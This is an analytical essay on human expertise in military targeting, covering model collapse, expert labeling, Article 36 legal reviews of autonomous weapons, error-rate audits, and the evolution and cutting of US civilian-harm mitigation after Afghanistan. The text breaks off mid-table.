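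Reviewers also add more when they have information the model lacks. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) looked for such information in decisions about emergency patients with bleeding in the stomach or bowel. They grouped 2,893 patients so that everyone in a group had identical values on the nine inputs to a standard risk score. No formula using only those inputs could tell the patients in a group apart, but physicians were still more likely to admit those who later did badly. The score was highly competitive with the physicians overall, but the physicians could get information it lacked by examining the patients.

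A targeting officer whose only view of a compound is the picture on Maven's screen is in a weaker position than those physicians, while one who can call the drone pilot, or who patrolled that street last year, is in a stronger one. An army could run a similar test on its own records to find out whether its reviewers contribute anything, if it also checked what the targets turned out to be.

### Training on a model's own output

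*Model collapse* is the decline in quality that can occur when models train on data that earlier models produced. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each later model on text generated by the one before it. Rare content disappeared first. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had become a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. The decline was minor when the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in each round's training data.

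Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) worked out why old data helps in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* In a simple statistical model, let E be the error of the first generation, trained on real data. If each generation's output replaces the previous data, the errors add up, and the error after n generations is

n × E

If each generation's output joins the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds

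(π²/6) × E ≈ 1.64 E

After ten generations, replacing the old training data each time gives ten times the original error, while adding to it gives less than twice the original error. Experiments with language and image models followed the same pattern.

The decline should be slower in a targeting loop than in these experiments, because the images are real, so only the labels carry the machine's influence, and because people reject some of the bad labels. It still seems wise to keep the labels that people made before they saw a machine's answer, and to record which ones those are. This takes almost no effort at the start, but an army that has mixed them with machine-influenced labels for five years may be unable to separate them.

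Loss of rare cases is a particular worry for targeting. A model could lose the ability to handle cases such as a school inside an old naval compound or a man with a rifle guarding a wedding, and still score well on average.

But original human data can go out of date. People apparently labeled the building in Minab, and their label was reasonable when the building belonged to the base. The mistake was keeping it after that changed. An archive of human data protects a model from drifting toward its own output, but it doesn't track changes in the world, so an army also needs new independent judgments. Getting new labels of fact mostly takes money, while labels of permission require people who can still make that judgment well.

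### Experts who disagree and outcomes nobody sees

When several people label the same image, developers often use the majority's answer. This works for identifying trucks, because a dissenter has usually made a mistake. But if three officers would approve a strike and two would refuse, a majority label makes the case look the same as one that all five would approve. De Wijze and colleagues' findings suggest that such splits would be common in judgments of proportionality. Recording the split would be better, because the software could then refer these cases to a commander.

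In most real archives, though, only one expert decided each case. De-Arteaga and colleagues developed a way to estimate agreement from such records, using data from a child abuse hotline. They train a model to predict what the call workers decided, then estimate how much each worker's past decisions influence each prediction. They infer that the workers would agree about a kind of call only if a confident prediction rests on the decisions of many workers, rather than one or two. The final model learns from call workers' decisions where the workers seem to agree and from recorded outcomes everywhere else.

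They wanted the workers' decisions because the outcomes were misleading. The hotline's existing model predicted whether a child would later be removed from home. But a social worker's visit might make a child safe without a removal, and the call would then look as if it had never been serious. Warnings before an attack create the same problem. If a commander phones the residents of a building, waits an hour and then bombs it without killing anyone, a model trained only on casualties could rate the building as safe to bomb without warning.

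Some outcomes are missing because they are visible only if the expert made a certain choice, which researchers call the *selective labels* problem. Hotline staff learn what was happening in a home only if a worker sends someone to look. A targeting staff may study a building it struck, but it has much less reason to go back to one it spared. If officers consistently refuse to strike ambulances, a model will have almost no outcomes from which to learn whether they were right. It would have to learn from the refusals themselves, which De-Arteaga and colleagues' method makes possible.

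The method did better than the existing approach at identifying high-risk calls that the removal data had missed. However, it assumes that experts who agree are right, and De-Arteaga and colleagues acknowledge that agreement may come from shared bias or error. If ten officers approve a compound as a target because they all read the same database entry, their agreement counts as only one piece of evidence.

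### What outcomes can settle

Someone who doubts that soldiers' judgment is needed could therefore reasonably propose labeling each strike by what it actually hit instead of by whether soldiers approved it. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards," not whether a person or a machine decides. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and checking results exposes these whether a person or a machine made them. Outcomes can replace expert labels better for some questions than for others.

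| Question | Can a later check supply the label? |
|---|---|
| Was the object a truck? | Yes, with better images or an inspection on the ground |
| Did the building hold ammunition? | Often, for example from explosions after the strike |
| How many civilians died? | Yes, if investigators look, though images from the air can miss people under rubble |
| How much did the strike weaken the enemy? | Partly, since nobody sees what would have happened without it |
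| Was it right to hold fire? | Sometimes, if someone keeps track of the target that was spared |
| Was the decision reasonable on the information available? | No |
| Was the expected civilian harm excessive? | No |

The first three questions cover much of what goes wrong. A model trained on verified casualty counts could plausibly predict how many people a bomb will kill better than most officers can, because it could learn from thousands of strikes, while an officer may hear about a few dozen. Someone has to count the casualties, however, and the Pentagon has cut the staff responsible for much of that work.

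The Minab case is weak support for the idea that safe targeting depends on practiced moral judgment, because a clerk with a recent photograph could have found the error. Judgment was needed earlier, when someone had to decide how old an entry could be before a person had to check it again, and whether to delay the first wave of strikes until those checks were done.

Outcomes can't supply the last two labels, however accurate the counts are. One strike might destroy a headquarters and another a parked supply truck, with each killing the six civilians it was expected to kill. A log of outcomes would show that both predictions were correct, but a person would still have to label the second strike as wrong.

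## Legal review of autonomous weapons and the expertise it takes

Most states have promised to check a new weapon before their forces use it, whether people write its rules by hand or train it on examples. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires this *legal review*, which determines whether the weapon's use would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers usually lead this kind of auditing. If they can do it well without help from people who have fought, that would cast doubt on the claim's fourth premise, that auditors lose what they need when officers lose practice.

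### What Article 36 requires

More than 170 states are party to the protocol, but *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 were known to review their weapons. The United States and Israel have not joined but conduct reviews. Buchan argues that a general duty to ensure respect for the law of war obliges states to review weapons before fielding them. Article 36 goes further than this duty because it applies from the moment a state begins to study a weapon and covers all the international law that binds the state, including human rights law.

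Article 36 also covers "means" of warfare, which include equipment that directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan puts Israel's Lavender and Gospel systems in this category because they identified people and buildings as possible targets in Gaza, even though officers made the final decisions. American policy requires reviews only of weapons and weapon systems, so a platform like Maven might not get one unless it counts as part of a weapon. Two Army lawyers, Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, point out in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* that another Pentagon directive still requires new information systems to comply with the law of armed conflict.

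A drone that circles over an area for two hours, looks for rocket launchers and dives on any it finds would need legal review at several stages. While the army is only studying the idea, the review can be brief. A lawyer might just tell the designers that the drone must be able to distinguish launchers from cranes. Once development starts, reviewers need to examine the drone more closely and see test results. If the army buys the drone abroad instead, it must still do its own review, because it can't rely on the seller's opinion or another state's. A last review comes before the drone enters service, and may be short if the earlier ones went well. The Australian Department of Defence requires its staff to involve its lawyers at every formal decision point.

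Reviewers often approve a weapon with conditions. In one of Buchan's examples, a reviewer allows an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack structures and vehicles only when nobody is in them. An army can put such conditions into the rules of engagement, so the commander who uses the weapon learns of the reviewer's concerns.

Under Buchan's test, a weapon that has passed review becomes "new" again if someone makes a material change to it. Software that defends a network needs another review if programmers modify it to pursue attackers onto their own networks, but a drone that has only been made lighter to save fuel does not. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Belgium reviews weapons already in its arsenal when a modification, such as an added accessory, alters their function.

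Article 36 doesn't require an ethical assessment. Some lawyers would base one on the Martens Clause, which refers to "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience," but Buchan thinks the clause only helps to interpret other rules. So a reviewer could properly approve a weapon that most experienced officers would find repugnant. Reviewers still need moral judgment wherever the law depends on it, above all in proportionality, and autonomy makes that part of the review much larger.

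### Why autonomy changes the review

Someone reviewing a rifle examines the wounds it causes and whether it can hit what a soldier aims at. The review doesn't cover the choice of target because the soldier makes that decision. In an autonomous drone, software selects the target. The drone's warhead may be ordinary, but if the software mistakes ambulances for launchers, a review of the warhead will miss the problem.

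In the Lieber Institute's *A Functional Approach* (2024), Colonel Damian Copeland of the Australian Defence Force describes four steps in the traditional review. Reviewers decide whether the item needs a review, look for a specific ban, apply the general bans on unnecessary suffering and indiscriminate effects, and add any limits from national policy. These steps don't normally cover distinction, proportionality or precautions in a particular attack. To fill this gap, Copeland proposes adding a *functional review* of each software task that targeting law regulates.

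For the drone, one such task is deciding that an object is a launcher. Reviewers would identify the rules that govern this decision and how well the drone must comply with them. They would work out where the army means to use it, obtain its performance data and assess the legal risk in each setting, since the drone might pass in open desert and fail in a town. They would also decide how much human control it needs, confirm who is responsible, and look for unreliable or unexplained behavior. Australia wrote this step into its review guide and planned to try it for 12 to 24 months from March 2024.

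States have accepted part of the idea. In 2023 the UN's expert group on autonomous weapons agreed by consensus that reviews should consider a system's technical performance, intended use, possible tasks and types of targets, according to the Lieber Institute's *Protracted Debate, Incremental Progress, Unexpected Outcomes*. But a state can consider all of these and still set a very low standard for each.

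Reviewers have to examine the software's share of target verification because a commander can't do all of it before launch. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari 2026) divides the commander's duty to verify targets into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and identifying the particular person or object to be attacked. Suppose an officer sends an autonomous drone to find launchers of one type in one valley before dark. She can check beforehand that there are launchers in the valley and that this type is a military objective, but she can't identify the particular launcher the drone will find, because nobody has seen it yet.

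Sari concludes that the officer cannot fully discharge the duty when she activates the drone, whereas the ICRC, on Sari's reading, suggests that she must. Sari's view describes the problem better, since nobody knows at launch whether the object the drone finds will be a launcher or a crane. The ICRC could answer that this uncertainty is a reason not to launch. Proportionality raises the same difficulty, because an officer can't weigh the harm from an attack until she knows what she is attacking. A reviewer therefore has to find out which parts of verification the drone does and test whether it does them well enough.

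Good test results may not be enough to settle a legal review. Buchan warns that if nobody can explain why a system distinguishes combatants from civilians so well, its record may be "more luck than judgement." The system may have learned from a biased sample, or it may keep learning after approval. An enemy can also exploit it, for example by altering a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military transport. If the developers can't resolve such doubts, Buchan would have reviewers confine the system to defensive tasks, limit it to predictable surroundings, require direct human control, or reject it.

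A specific ban on some autonomous weapons would have made reviews easier, because it takes less judgment to apply than a general rule. States could have started negotiating one at the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which ended on November 21, 2026. According to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), they agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument." Russia had refused to accept the word "negotiate," and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" was also removed. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that it is still undecided whether future measures will be legally binding.

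For now, each state applies general rules to its own weapons. In *Article 36 reviews and addressing Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, the campaigner Elizabeth Minor (2016) warned that national reviews could reach inconsistent results and allow unacceptable technology. That seems likely as long as states can choose different standards and keep their reviews secret.

### What operational experience adds

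Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, so someone has to tell them how units will use it. A drone's sponsor may write that units will fly it in daylight over open country. An officer who has run a brigade's strikes would probably add that a battalion under rocket fire at dusk, with its artillery an hour away, will send the drone to the edge of a town. If the reviewers expect this use, they can test for it or forbid it.

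The setting can matter more than the machine's accuracy. Suppose the drone attacks 90% of the launchers it sees and 1% of all other vehicles. In a desert with 50 launchers and 100 other vehicles, it will make 45 correct attacks and about one wrong one. In a valley with 50 launchers and 4,000 other vehicles, it will make the same 45 correct attacks but about 40 wrong ones. Engineers can measure the two percentages on a test range, and analysts can count the vehicles in satellite images. Someone who has served in the valley might know that farmers there carry irrigation pipes on trailers in April, and that the pipes look like launch tubes from above.

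That officer's knowledge is also useful for designing tests. Copeland wants realistic scenarios that vary the terrain, weather and tactical situation. *Table Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, describes exercises in which technical, military and legal experts worked through varied scenarios. UNIDIR has since published a collection of realistic uses of autonomous weapons, as TRANSCEND Media Service (2026) reported in July. Such a collection passes on some experience to people who lack it. But tests also need to include an intelligent enemy, and a real enemy can read the published scenarios and prepare something different.

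Next, the army has to decide how many errors it will tolerate. A more cautious drone attacks fewer trailers but also fewer launchers, and the remaining launchers may fire on a base or a town. Officers can describe the harm each mistake would do, but weighing one against the other is a policy decision, as it is with proportionality.

An obvious minimum standard is that the machine should do at least as well as trained people. To apply it, testers need trained people to attempt the same cases. This is fairly easy for recognizing tanks, as the comparison of soldiers with Maven showed. It is harder for deciding whether to attack a launcher parked beside a clinic, because testers need officers who are good at such decisions and some account of what makes a decision good. The human standard can also fall over time. If the officers in the comparison group have had less practice than their predecessors,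 a machine could pass without being any better than one that failed ten years earlier.

Finally, somebody has to notice when the conditions that justified an approval no longer hold. The farmers may start carrying pipes in October too, or the enemy may move its launchers into barns. If only software changes trigger a new review, neither of these would lead to one.

### Changes made near the front

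McKee and Colclough discuss a scenario from a May 2025 symposium on the future of warfare and the law. An enemy puts tires on its tanks, and autonomous weapons stop recognizing the tanks. Programmers can retrain the software, perhaps within hours, but the enemy will then try something else. In Ukraine, each side already responds to the other's innovations at about this pace.

One office, the Judge Advocate General's National Security Law Division, does the US Army's legal reviews of weapons. If soldiers change a fielded weapon in a way that substantially alters its intended use or expected effects, the original legal opinion is no longer valid and the office must do a new review. McKee and Colclough think the office can't keep up with tactical innovation, and ask when retraining an approved system on new enemy tactics should count as a substantial change.

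The tire case shows how difficult that question is. The update changes neither the warhead nor the intended use, which is still to attack tanks. But software that has learned to recognize a tank under a pile of tires might also mistake a farm truck carrying tires for a tank. An army that looked only at the intended use could therefore approve the update without checking for the mistake most likely to kill someone. A better rule would require a check of any update that could change which objects the weapon attacks by mistake. Many updates would meet that test, so the army would need a quick way to check them.

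McKee and Colclough offer three ways to speed things up:

- Legal advisers in units could do a preliminary review and send it up for final approval as the weapon matures.
- Headquarters could approve a basic system and let the commander and lawyers in a theater of war review its modifications.
- A central board could set priorities and use AI to screen requests, so that urgent ones go first.

The first two would bring reviewers closer to people who know what is on the roads that week. A brigade lawyer can ask a scout whether trucks in the area carry tires. But Buchan doubts that commanders and their legal advisers in the field will always have the technical knowledge to review AI, or be able to reach someone who has it. The obvious compromise is for headquarters to prepare a set of tests in advance, including some with ordinary civilian vehicles, and for the unit to add its own cases before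 using the update. This would take hours instead of months, but the result would depend heavily on who in the unit chose the cases.

Peacetime purchasing has a similar problem. Netta Goussac and Rain Liivoja, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities* (2025), compare buying some military AI to buying a service, because the supplier keeps changing it. A single review before delivery suits a shell much better than software with monthly updates. Copeland would continue the review throughout a weapon's service, while Buchan thinks the law requires a new one only after a material change. Buchan may be right about the law, but an army that follows only that rule still needs another way to find out when its weapon starts making more mistakes.

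### An audit that reviewers could run

Suppose a system is wrong in 2% of its decisions in the spring and 4% in the fall. Auditors take a random sample from each period and check every decision in it. They accept a 5% risk of raising an alarm when nothing has changed, and want an 80% chance of noticing a change this large. If p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates, the number of decisions they must check in each period is roughly

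n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from the 5% and the 80%. With rates of 0.02 and 0.04, the samples would be about 1,140 decisions in the spring and another 1,140 in the fall. If a proper check takes an hour, each sample would take one officer about 28 weeks.

This assumes that the reviewers recognize every error. If they miss half, they will report error rates of 1% and 2%. These are closer together than the true rates, so the auditors need about 2,320 decisions from each period.

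| Errors that reviewers catch | True rates | Reported rates | Decisions to check in each period |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2%, then 4% | 2%, then 4% | About 1,140 |
| Half | 2%, then 4% | 1%, then 2% | About 2,320 |
| All in spring, half in fall | 2%, then 4% | 2%, then 2% | No number is enough |

In the last row, the machine makes more errors but the reviewers catch a smaller share of them, so the reported error rate stays the same. A larger sample only makes the auditors more confident in the wrong answer. An army could end up in this position if it used falling or steady error reports to justify giving reviewers less practice.

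Auditors can partly guard against this by mixing in cases they know to be wrong. If reviewers find only 50 of 100 planted errors, the auditors know to double the reported error rate. But the planted errors have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, and an auditor who has never seen a pipe trailer won't think to include one among the planted cases.

At the pace of the Iran war, about 340 targets a day, an army would generate 1,140 decisions in less than four days, but a small fleet that makes 20 decisions a month would need almost five years. Over those 1,140 decisions, a system with a 4% error rate would make about 46 mistakes, twice as many as at the approved rate. When decisions are rare, investigating each mistake closely is therefore more useful than waiting for a trend.

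### Where the reviewers will come from

Legal reviewers don't need combat experience. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), serving military lawyers on the staff of its doctrine center conduct British reviews. The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *Weapons Law and the Legal Review of Weapons 2025* also trains civilians, offering lawyers, diplomats and other officials the skills to review any category of new weapon. These people could do reviews even with a shortage of officers who have made decisions about lethal force.

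They would lose some of their advisers, though. According to the ICRC's guide to reviews, as Buchan quotes it, military expertise is essential, along with legal, medical, technical and environmental expertise. The military adviser knows about the dusk launches and the pipe trailers. If an army automates strikes on vehicles in 2030, an officer who joins that year could be advising reviewers in 2045 without ever having decided on such a strike. She might still have learned a lot from exercises and old cases, but nobody would have seen how well she judged a real strike.

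Borrowing expertise from allies could help. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a March 2025 meeting in Geneva, the third of its kind organized by Australia, where government experts described how their countries review weapons. But states usually classify the reviews themselves, so they can share procedures more easily than details of what went wrong with a particular weapon. An ally that has automated the same strikes will also be short of this expertise.

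Engineers may reply that reviewers need better tests rather than more veterans. Vestner and Rossi, in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, assign the problem of unpredictable AI to technical verification and validation, which generally comes before the legal review. If a system handles 3,000 representative cases without an error, testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about one in a thousand. A simulator can run that many cases in an afternoon, which is more than any officer sees in a career. Manufacturers may also have extensive performance data, though Goussac and Liivoja found that contracts and trade secrets can keep it from reviewers.

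This reply is convincing for some weapons. The Phalanx gun, which Sari traces back to 1980, shoots down missiles and aircraft that threaten ships. Hardly anyone has practice judging whether to fire at a missile seconds before impact, but reviewers don't need it, because they can measure whether the gun hits missiles and doesn't fire at friendly aircraft. In March 2026, the ICRC (2026) said autonomous weapons were still mostly used against targets such as missiles, radars and warships, generally where no civilians were present, but warned that these limits were loosening.

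The drone over the valley is harder to review, because the 3,000 cases have to be representative. Simulation can still help a lot. The DARPA-funded benchmark revealed that a drone was marking targets beside bystanders, and a program that searches for failures might find the pipe trailer before any officer mentions it. Sensors can also detect changes in traffic. With enough footage from real wars, engineers may eventually model civilian movement more accurately than a veteran of one valley could describe it.

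Suppose a simulator's civilians always run from gunfire. Real parents may drive toward it to reach their children at a school on the other side. A machine that treats a car speeding toward the fighting as hostile would pass every simulated test, and more tests would not expose the mistake. Someone who has stood at a roadblock might notice that the simulation leaves out these parents. Engineers could also learn this from footage if someone had investigated the shootings and recorded who was in the cars.

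Testers also need to know the right answer to each case. They know where they put the launchers, but neither a simulator nor a log of outcomes can establish whether hitting one beside a clinic would cause excessive harm. An army can get many such judgments from a small group of experienced officers and lawyers and reuse them in thousands of tests. This makes the shortage easier to manage, but any mistake in a judgment will be repeated in every test that uses it.

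## How field experience corrects the rules: Afghanistan and US civilian harm policy

Legal reviewers try to predict how a weapon will behave in a war. Once the war starts, an army can also learn from the harm its rules fail to prevent. *Civilian harm mitigation* is organized work to prevent, track, investigate and learn from harm to civilians in military operations. In a well-documented example, the NATO-led force in Afghanistan adopted limits on air strikes that were stricter than the law required. The case shows what it takes to correct a rule even when people, rather than autonomous weapons, choose the targets.

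### From Azizabad to the tactical directive

On August 22, 2008, American and Afghan troops raiding the village of Azizabad called in air strikes. The UN mission in Afghanistan concluded that 90 civilians had died, 60 of them children. The US military at first reported killing only militants, then conceded a handful of civilian deaths. It reopened the case after phone video of the bodies became public, and concluded that 33 civilians had died.

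The NATO-led force set up a civilian casualty tracking cell that year. Before then, a commander could investigate a bad strike but had no central record to compare it with. The cell gathered reports from many units, so its staff could look for patterns across incidents. But it relied heavily on those units, which could not report deaths they didn't know about.

General David McKiernan, the force's commander, tightened the guidance on air strikes in September 2008. In May 2009, American aircraft bombed buildings in the village of Granai during a long fight with the Taliban. The Afghan government counted 140 civilian dead, while American investigators estimated 26 but accepted that the number might be as high as 86. The investigators judged the attack lawful, but found that the last strikes, by a B-1 bomber, had departed from the command's guidance and that nobody had been able to tell whether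 civilians were in the buildings.

General Stanley McChrystal took command in June and issued a new tactical directive in July. It allowed air strikes and artillery fire on homes only under narrow conditions, with an exception for troops who had no other way to defend themselves. A patrol under fire from a family's compound was expected to pull back if it safely could, even if the gunmen escaped and the law would have permitted bombing the compound.

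McChrystal was concerned about both whether each attack was proportionate and how many such attacks would affect a campaign that depended on Afghans' support. ProPublica describes his "insurgent math," in which every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies. He also conceded in the directive that he could not prescribe the right use of force for every situation, and he asked troops to act on its intent, which still relied on their judgment.

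That September, a German colonel near Kunduz ordered an air strike on two fuel trucks that the Taliban had hijacked. It killed around 100 people, many of them villagers collecting fuel. The colonel had obtained the aircraft by reporting that troops were in contact with the enemy, which was untrue. The rule depended on information from the person requesting the strike, much as the ethical governor depended on someone's rating of military necessity.

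Checkpoint shootings show more clearly what a central record adds. A soldier who shoots a driver for failing to stop may find no bomb in the car and still think the shot was reasonable, because the next driver might have one. In March 2010, McChrystal told troops that they had "shot an amazing number of people" at checkpoints and near convoys, and that none, to his knowledge, had proved to be a threat. A soldier can learn little from shooting one harmless driver, but a long series of such shootings suggests that drivers do not understand the signals to stop. A central record can therefore partly make up for the poor feedback soldiers get on wrongful shootings.

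### What Sewall and Lewis added

In 2010, Sarah Sewall of Harvard and Larry Lewis of the Center for Naval Analyses led the *Joint Civilian Casualty Study*, which examined how American forces in Afghanistan had harmed civilians and how they could harm fewer. They concluded that troops could often reduce civilian casualties without putting themselves or the mission at greater risk. Lewis has since stressed that a force can comply fully with the law and still cause many avoidable deaths. He has attributed roughly half of the Afghan incidents to troops mistaking civilians for fighters.

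These findings suggest remedies other than a limit on bombing, because someone who has mistaken a farmer for a fighter will think the strike satisfies the limit. A better remedy is what Lewis calls tactical patience, which means waiting, when possible, until it is clearer what is happening. The sergeant watching two men dig beside a road waited ten more minutes and saw a lamp, then running water. The Army included such advice in a 2012 manual on civilian casualties.

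Later commanders kept revising the rules. General David Petraeus, who replaced McChrystal in the summer of 2010, kept the main restrictions but barred subordinate commanders from adding stricter ones without permission. This suggests that the force was also correcting rules that lower headquarters had made too strict. General John Allen tightened the limits again in June 2012, after an air strike in Logar province killed 18 civilians.

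### What the UN's counts show

The UN mission's annual reports break down deaths by the side responsible. "Pro-government forces" includes both Afghan and international forces, and the total includes deaths the mission could not attribute to either side.

| Year | All civilian deaths | By insurgents | By pro-government forces | Of those, from air strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 1,523 | 700 | 629 | – |
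| 2008 | 2,118 | 1,160 | 828 | 552 |
| 2009 | 2,412 | 1,630 | 596 | 359 |
| 2010 | 2,777 | 2,080 | 440 | 171 |
| 2011 | 3,021 | 2,332 | 410 | 187 |

Pro-government forces killed 47% fewer civilians in 2010 than in 2008. Their share of all civilian deaths fell further, from 39% to 16%, but this exaggerates the improvement because insurgents were killing many more civilians.

The air strike figures are the best evidence that the rules mattered. Between 2008 and 2010, civilian deaths from air strikes fell by 381, while those from all other actions by pro-government forces fell by only 7, from 276 to 269. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from the kind of attack that the directives restricted. The US Air Force counted about 5,000 weapons released by aircraft in each of those two years, so the drop did not come from using fewer weapons. The number of civilians killed per 100 weapons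 fell from about 11 to about 3.

The rules probably saved a substantial number of lives, but nobody can tell from the counts how many. Over the same period, the United States roughly tripled its troops and flew more surveillance drones, and commanders were shifting to a strategy of protecting the population. Better surveillance can prevent civilian deaths under any set of rules. A few strikes can also change a year's total, and Azizabad alone accounts for 90 of the 552 deaths in 2008. The old rules didn't stay in force in any part of Afghanistan that could serve as a comparison.

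### Whether civilian deaths fed the insurgency

Researchers have tested a prediction that follows from McChrystal's argument for restraint. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties in Afghanistan and Iraq*, a 2010 working paper, Luke Condra and colleagues compared Afghan districts with similar past trends in violence. After a typical incident in which international forces harmed civilians, an average-sized district had about six more violent incidents over the next six weeks. They attribute this to revenge. A later survey experiment by Jason Lyall, Graeme Blair and Kosuke Imai found that people harmed by international forces supported those forces less and the Taliban more, while harm by the Taliban did little to increase support for international forces.

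Other work by Lyall complicates the explanation. *Bombing to Lose?* uses records of nearly 23,000 air strikes and shows of force in Afghanistan. Insurgent attacks increased near bombed places for at least 90 days, but civilian deaths explained little of the increase. Lyall thinks insurgents hit back to protect their reputation. In an earlier study of Chechnya, Lyall found that insurgent attacks fell by about a quarter in villages shelled by Russian artillery, compared with similar villages that were not shelled.

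If insurgents mostly respond to being bombed, careful bombing would provoke them about as much as careless bombing. The directive would then have saved civilians without weakening the insurgency much. The evidence supports a local revenge effect in Afghanistan fairly well, but nothing as precise as ten new enemies for each death. An army that spares civilians only because it expects fewer attacks could also change its mind after reading the Chechen study, whereas one that spares them for their own sake would have no reason to.

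### Who pushed for the change

The Afghan rules came partly from soldiers learning from their own mistakes and partly from outside pressure. After Azizabad, the military corrected its account because villagers had filmed the dead and the UN and reporters had disputed the official version. President Hamid Karzai protested repeatedly, and the Afghan cabinet called for new terms for foreign forces. Without this pressure, the records might have shown almost no civilian deaths at Azizabad, and a tracking cell would have had little to learn from the incident.

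Commanders also had a strategic reason to listen. American counterinsurgency doctrine, which the Army and Marines had rewritten in 2006, held that the population's support would decide this kind of war. Karzai had complained about civilian deaths for years before the strictest rules came in, so protest probably had more effect once commanders believed the deaths were losing them the war.

Practitioners mostly identified what was going wrong and how to fix it, so "practitioner-designed" would be a fairer label than "practitioner-driven." A protester can establish that a strike killed a family, but someone who knows how patrols call for aircraft is better placed to say what the patrol could have done instead.

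Many soldiers thought that the rules endangered them. In September 2009, an ambush in the village of Ganjgal killed five Americans, and survivors complained that a command post had refused their requests for artillery. Army investigators mainly blamed negligent leadership at the command post, not the directive. But the rules may have contributed indirectly, because an officer who fears blame for civilian deaths may refuse help that the rules allow. Petraeus's ban on extra restrictions addressed part of this problem. American deaths and troop numbers both roughly tripled between 2008 and 2010, so the totals don't show whether the rules made each soldier's job more dangerous.

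### From wartime lessons to a permanent program

The lessons faded after the force that had learned them shrank. ProPublica lists several later disasters. In 2015, an American gunship fired on a hospital in Kunduz for more than an hour and killed 42 people. In one week of March 2017, three attacks on Islamic State in Syria and Iraq killed about 190 civilians. A RAND Corporation study of the fighting in the Syrian city of Raqqa found that military leaders too often dismissed reports of civilian casualties and too rarely learned from strikes that went wrong. The Army's manual was available throughout, but publishing it was evidently not enough to keep its lessons in use.

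The push for reform again came partly from outside the military. In 2018, Congress passed a law requiring a policy on civilian casualties. In August 2021, a missile strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine relatives, seven of them children. ProPublica credits that strike and a *New York Times* series on air strikes with prompting Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin to act. He released the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022.

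The plan had 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by the end of September 2025. An earlier audit, cited by the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026), found that the plan captured 61 of 68 recommendations from nine studies, the earliest from April 2013. In December 2023, the Pentagon issued Instruction 3000.17, which turned the policy into standing orders for the whole department. It is separate from Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. Madison Hunke of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, told The Intercept (2026) that both the law and the policy rested on years of hard lessons from Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria.

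The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence was established in 2023 to collect and teach such lessons. Its first director, Michael McNerney, had been lead author on the Raqqa study. According to the Daily Herald, its civilian staff included 12 veterans with backgrounds in areas such as targeting, intelligence and civil affairs. Other specialists joined regional headquarters and mapped where civilians lived and worked, questioned proposed targets and assessed reports of harm.

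Wes Bryant, a former special operations targeter who led the Center's assessments of civilian harm, gave ProPublica an example of how this worked. At the Joint Special Operations Command, Admiral Frank Bradley ordered thorough reviews of past strikes that had killed civilians and used the findings to require changes. Bryant regarded him as a model. After a promotion, Bradley defended a second strike on an alleged drug boat that killed survivors of the first. An officer can learn to avoid hitting civilians by mistake and still make a decision that many lawyers consider illegal.

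Bryant also said that every command first responds to an allegation with "No, we didn't kill civilians." That was also the first response to Azizabad. Specialists who aren't responsible for a strike are useful partly because they have less reason to defend it.

The program had weaknesses before it was cut. The inspector general found that the committee in charge did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024, and that 14 parts of the department had trouble hiring and training qualified people. Most regional and specialist commands had not recently carried out strikes, so their staffs had little relevant experience. Critics told ProPublica that the laws of war and existing targeting procedures already protected civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate.

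One unfinished task in the plan was to standardize the terms for how certain people are about a target. The Joint Staff included such terms throughout its doctrine, but doctrine is advisory, and the evaluators noted that it set no level of certainty officers had to reach before attacking. The Joint Staff replied that the plan had asked only for common terms. Either way, an engineer setting a machine's certainty threshold would have found no agreed human standard to copy.

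### The program's decline

Shortly after taking office in early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked senior commanders about cutting the civilian-protection program and gave them three options: cut 65% of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington, or close the program. ProPublica later obtained the responses, and Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reprints its account. Nine commanders chose the first option, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three. Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, warned that cuts would increase the risk of hitting the wrong targets. But the Army's civilian leadership called the program redundant and wanted to end it.

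In March 2025, officials told employees that the Center and the Pentagon's policy office for civilian harm would both close, The Spokesman-Review reported. The department could not legally close the Center without Congress, so it kept a much smaller one. The Center's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, seven civilians and two service members, according to an annual report that the Pentagon had not yet released when The Intercept described it in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Center still had nine staff in July 2026.

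Estimates of the whole program's size before the cuts range from more than 150 people to just under 200. About two dozen remained when the war with Iran began, some part-time. The inspector general's May 2026 report and later press accounts show losses at each step of the process that once corrected the rules in Afghanistan.

| Step | What the program provided | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
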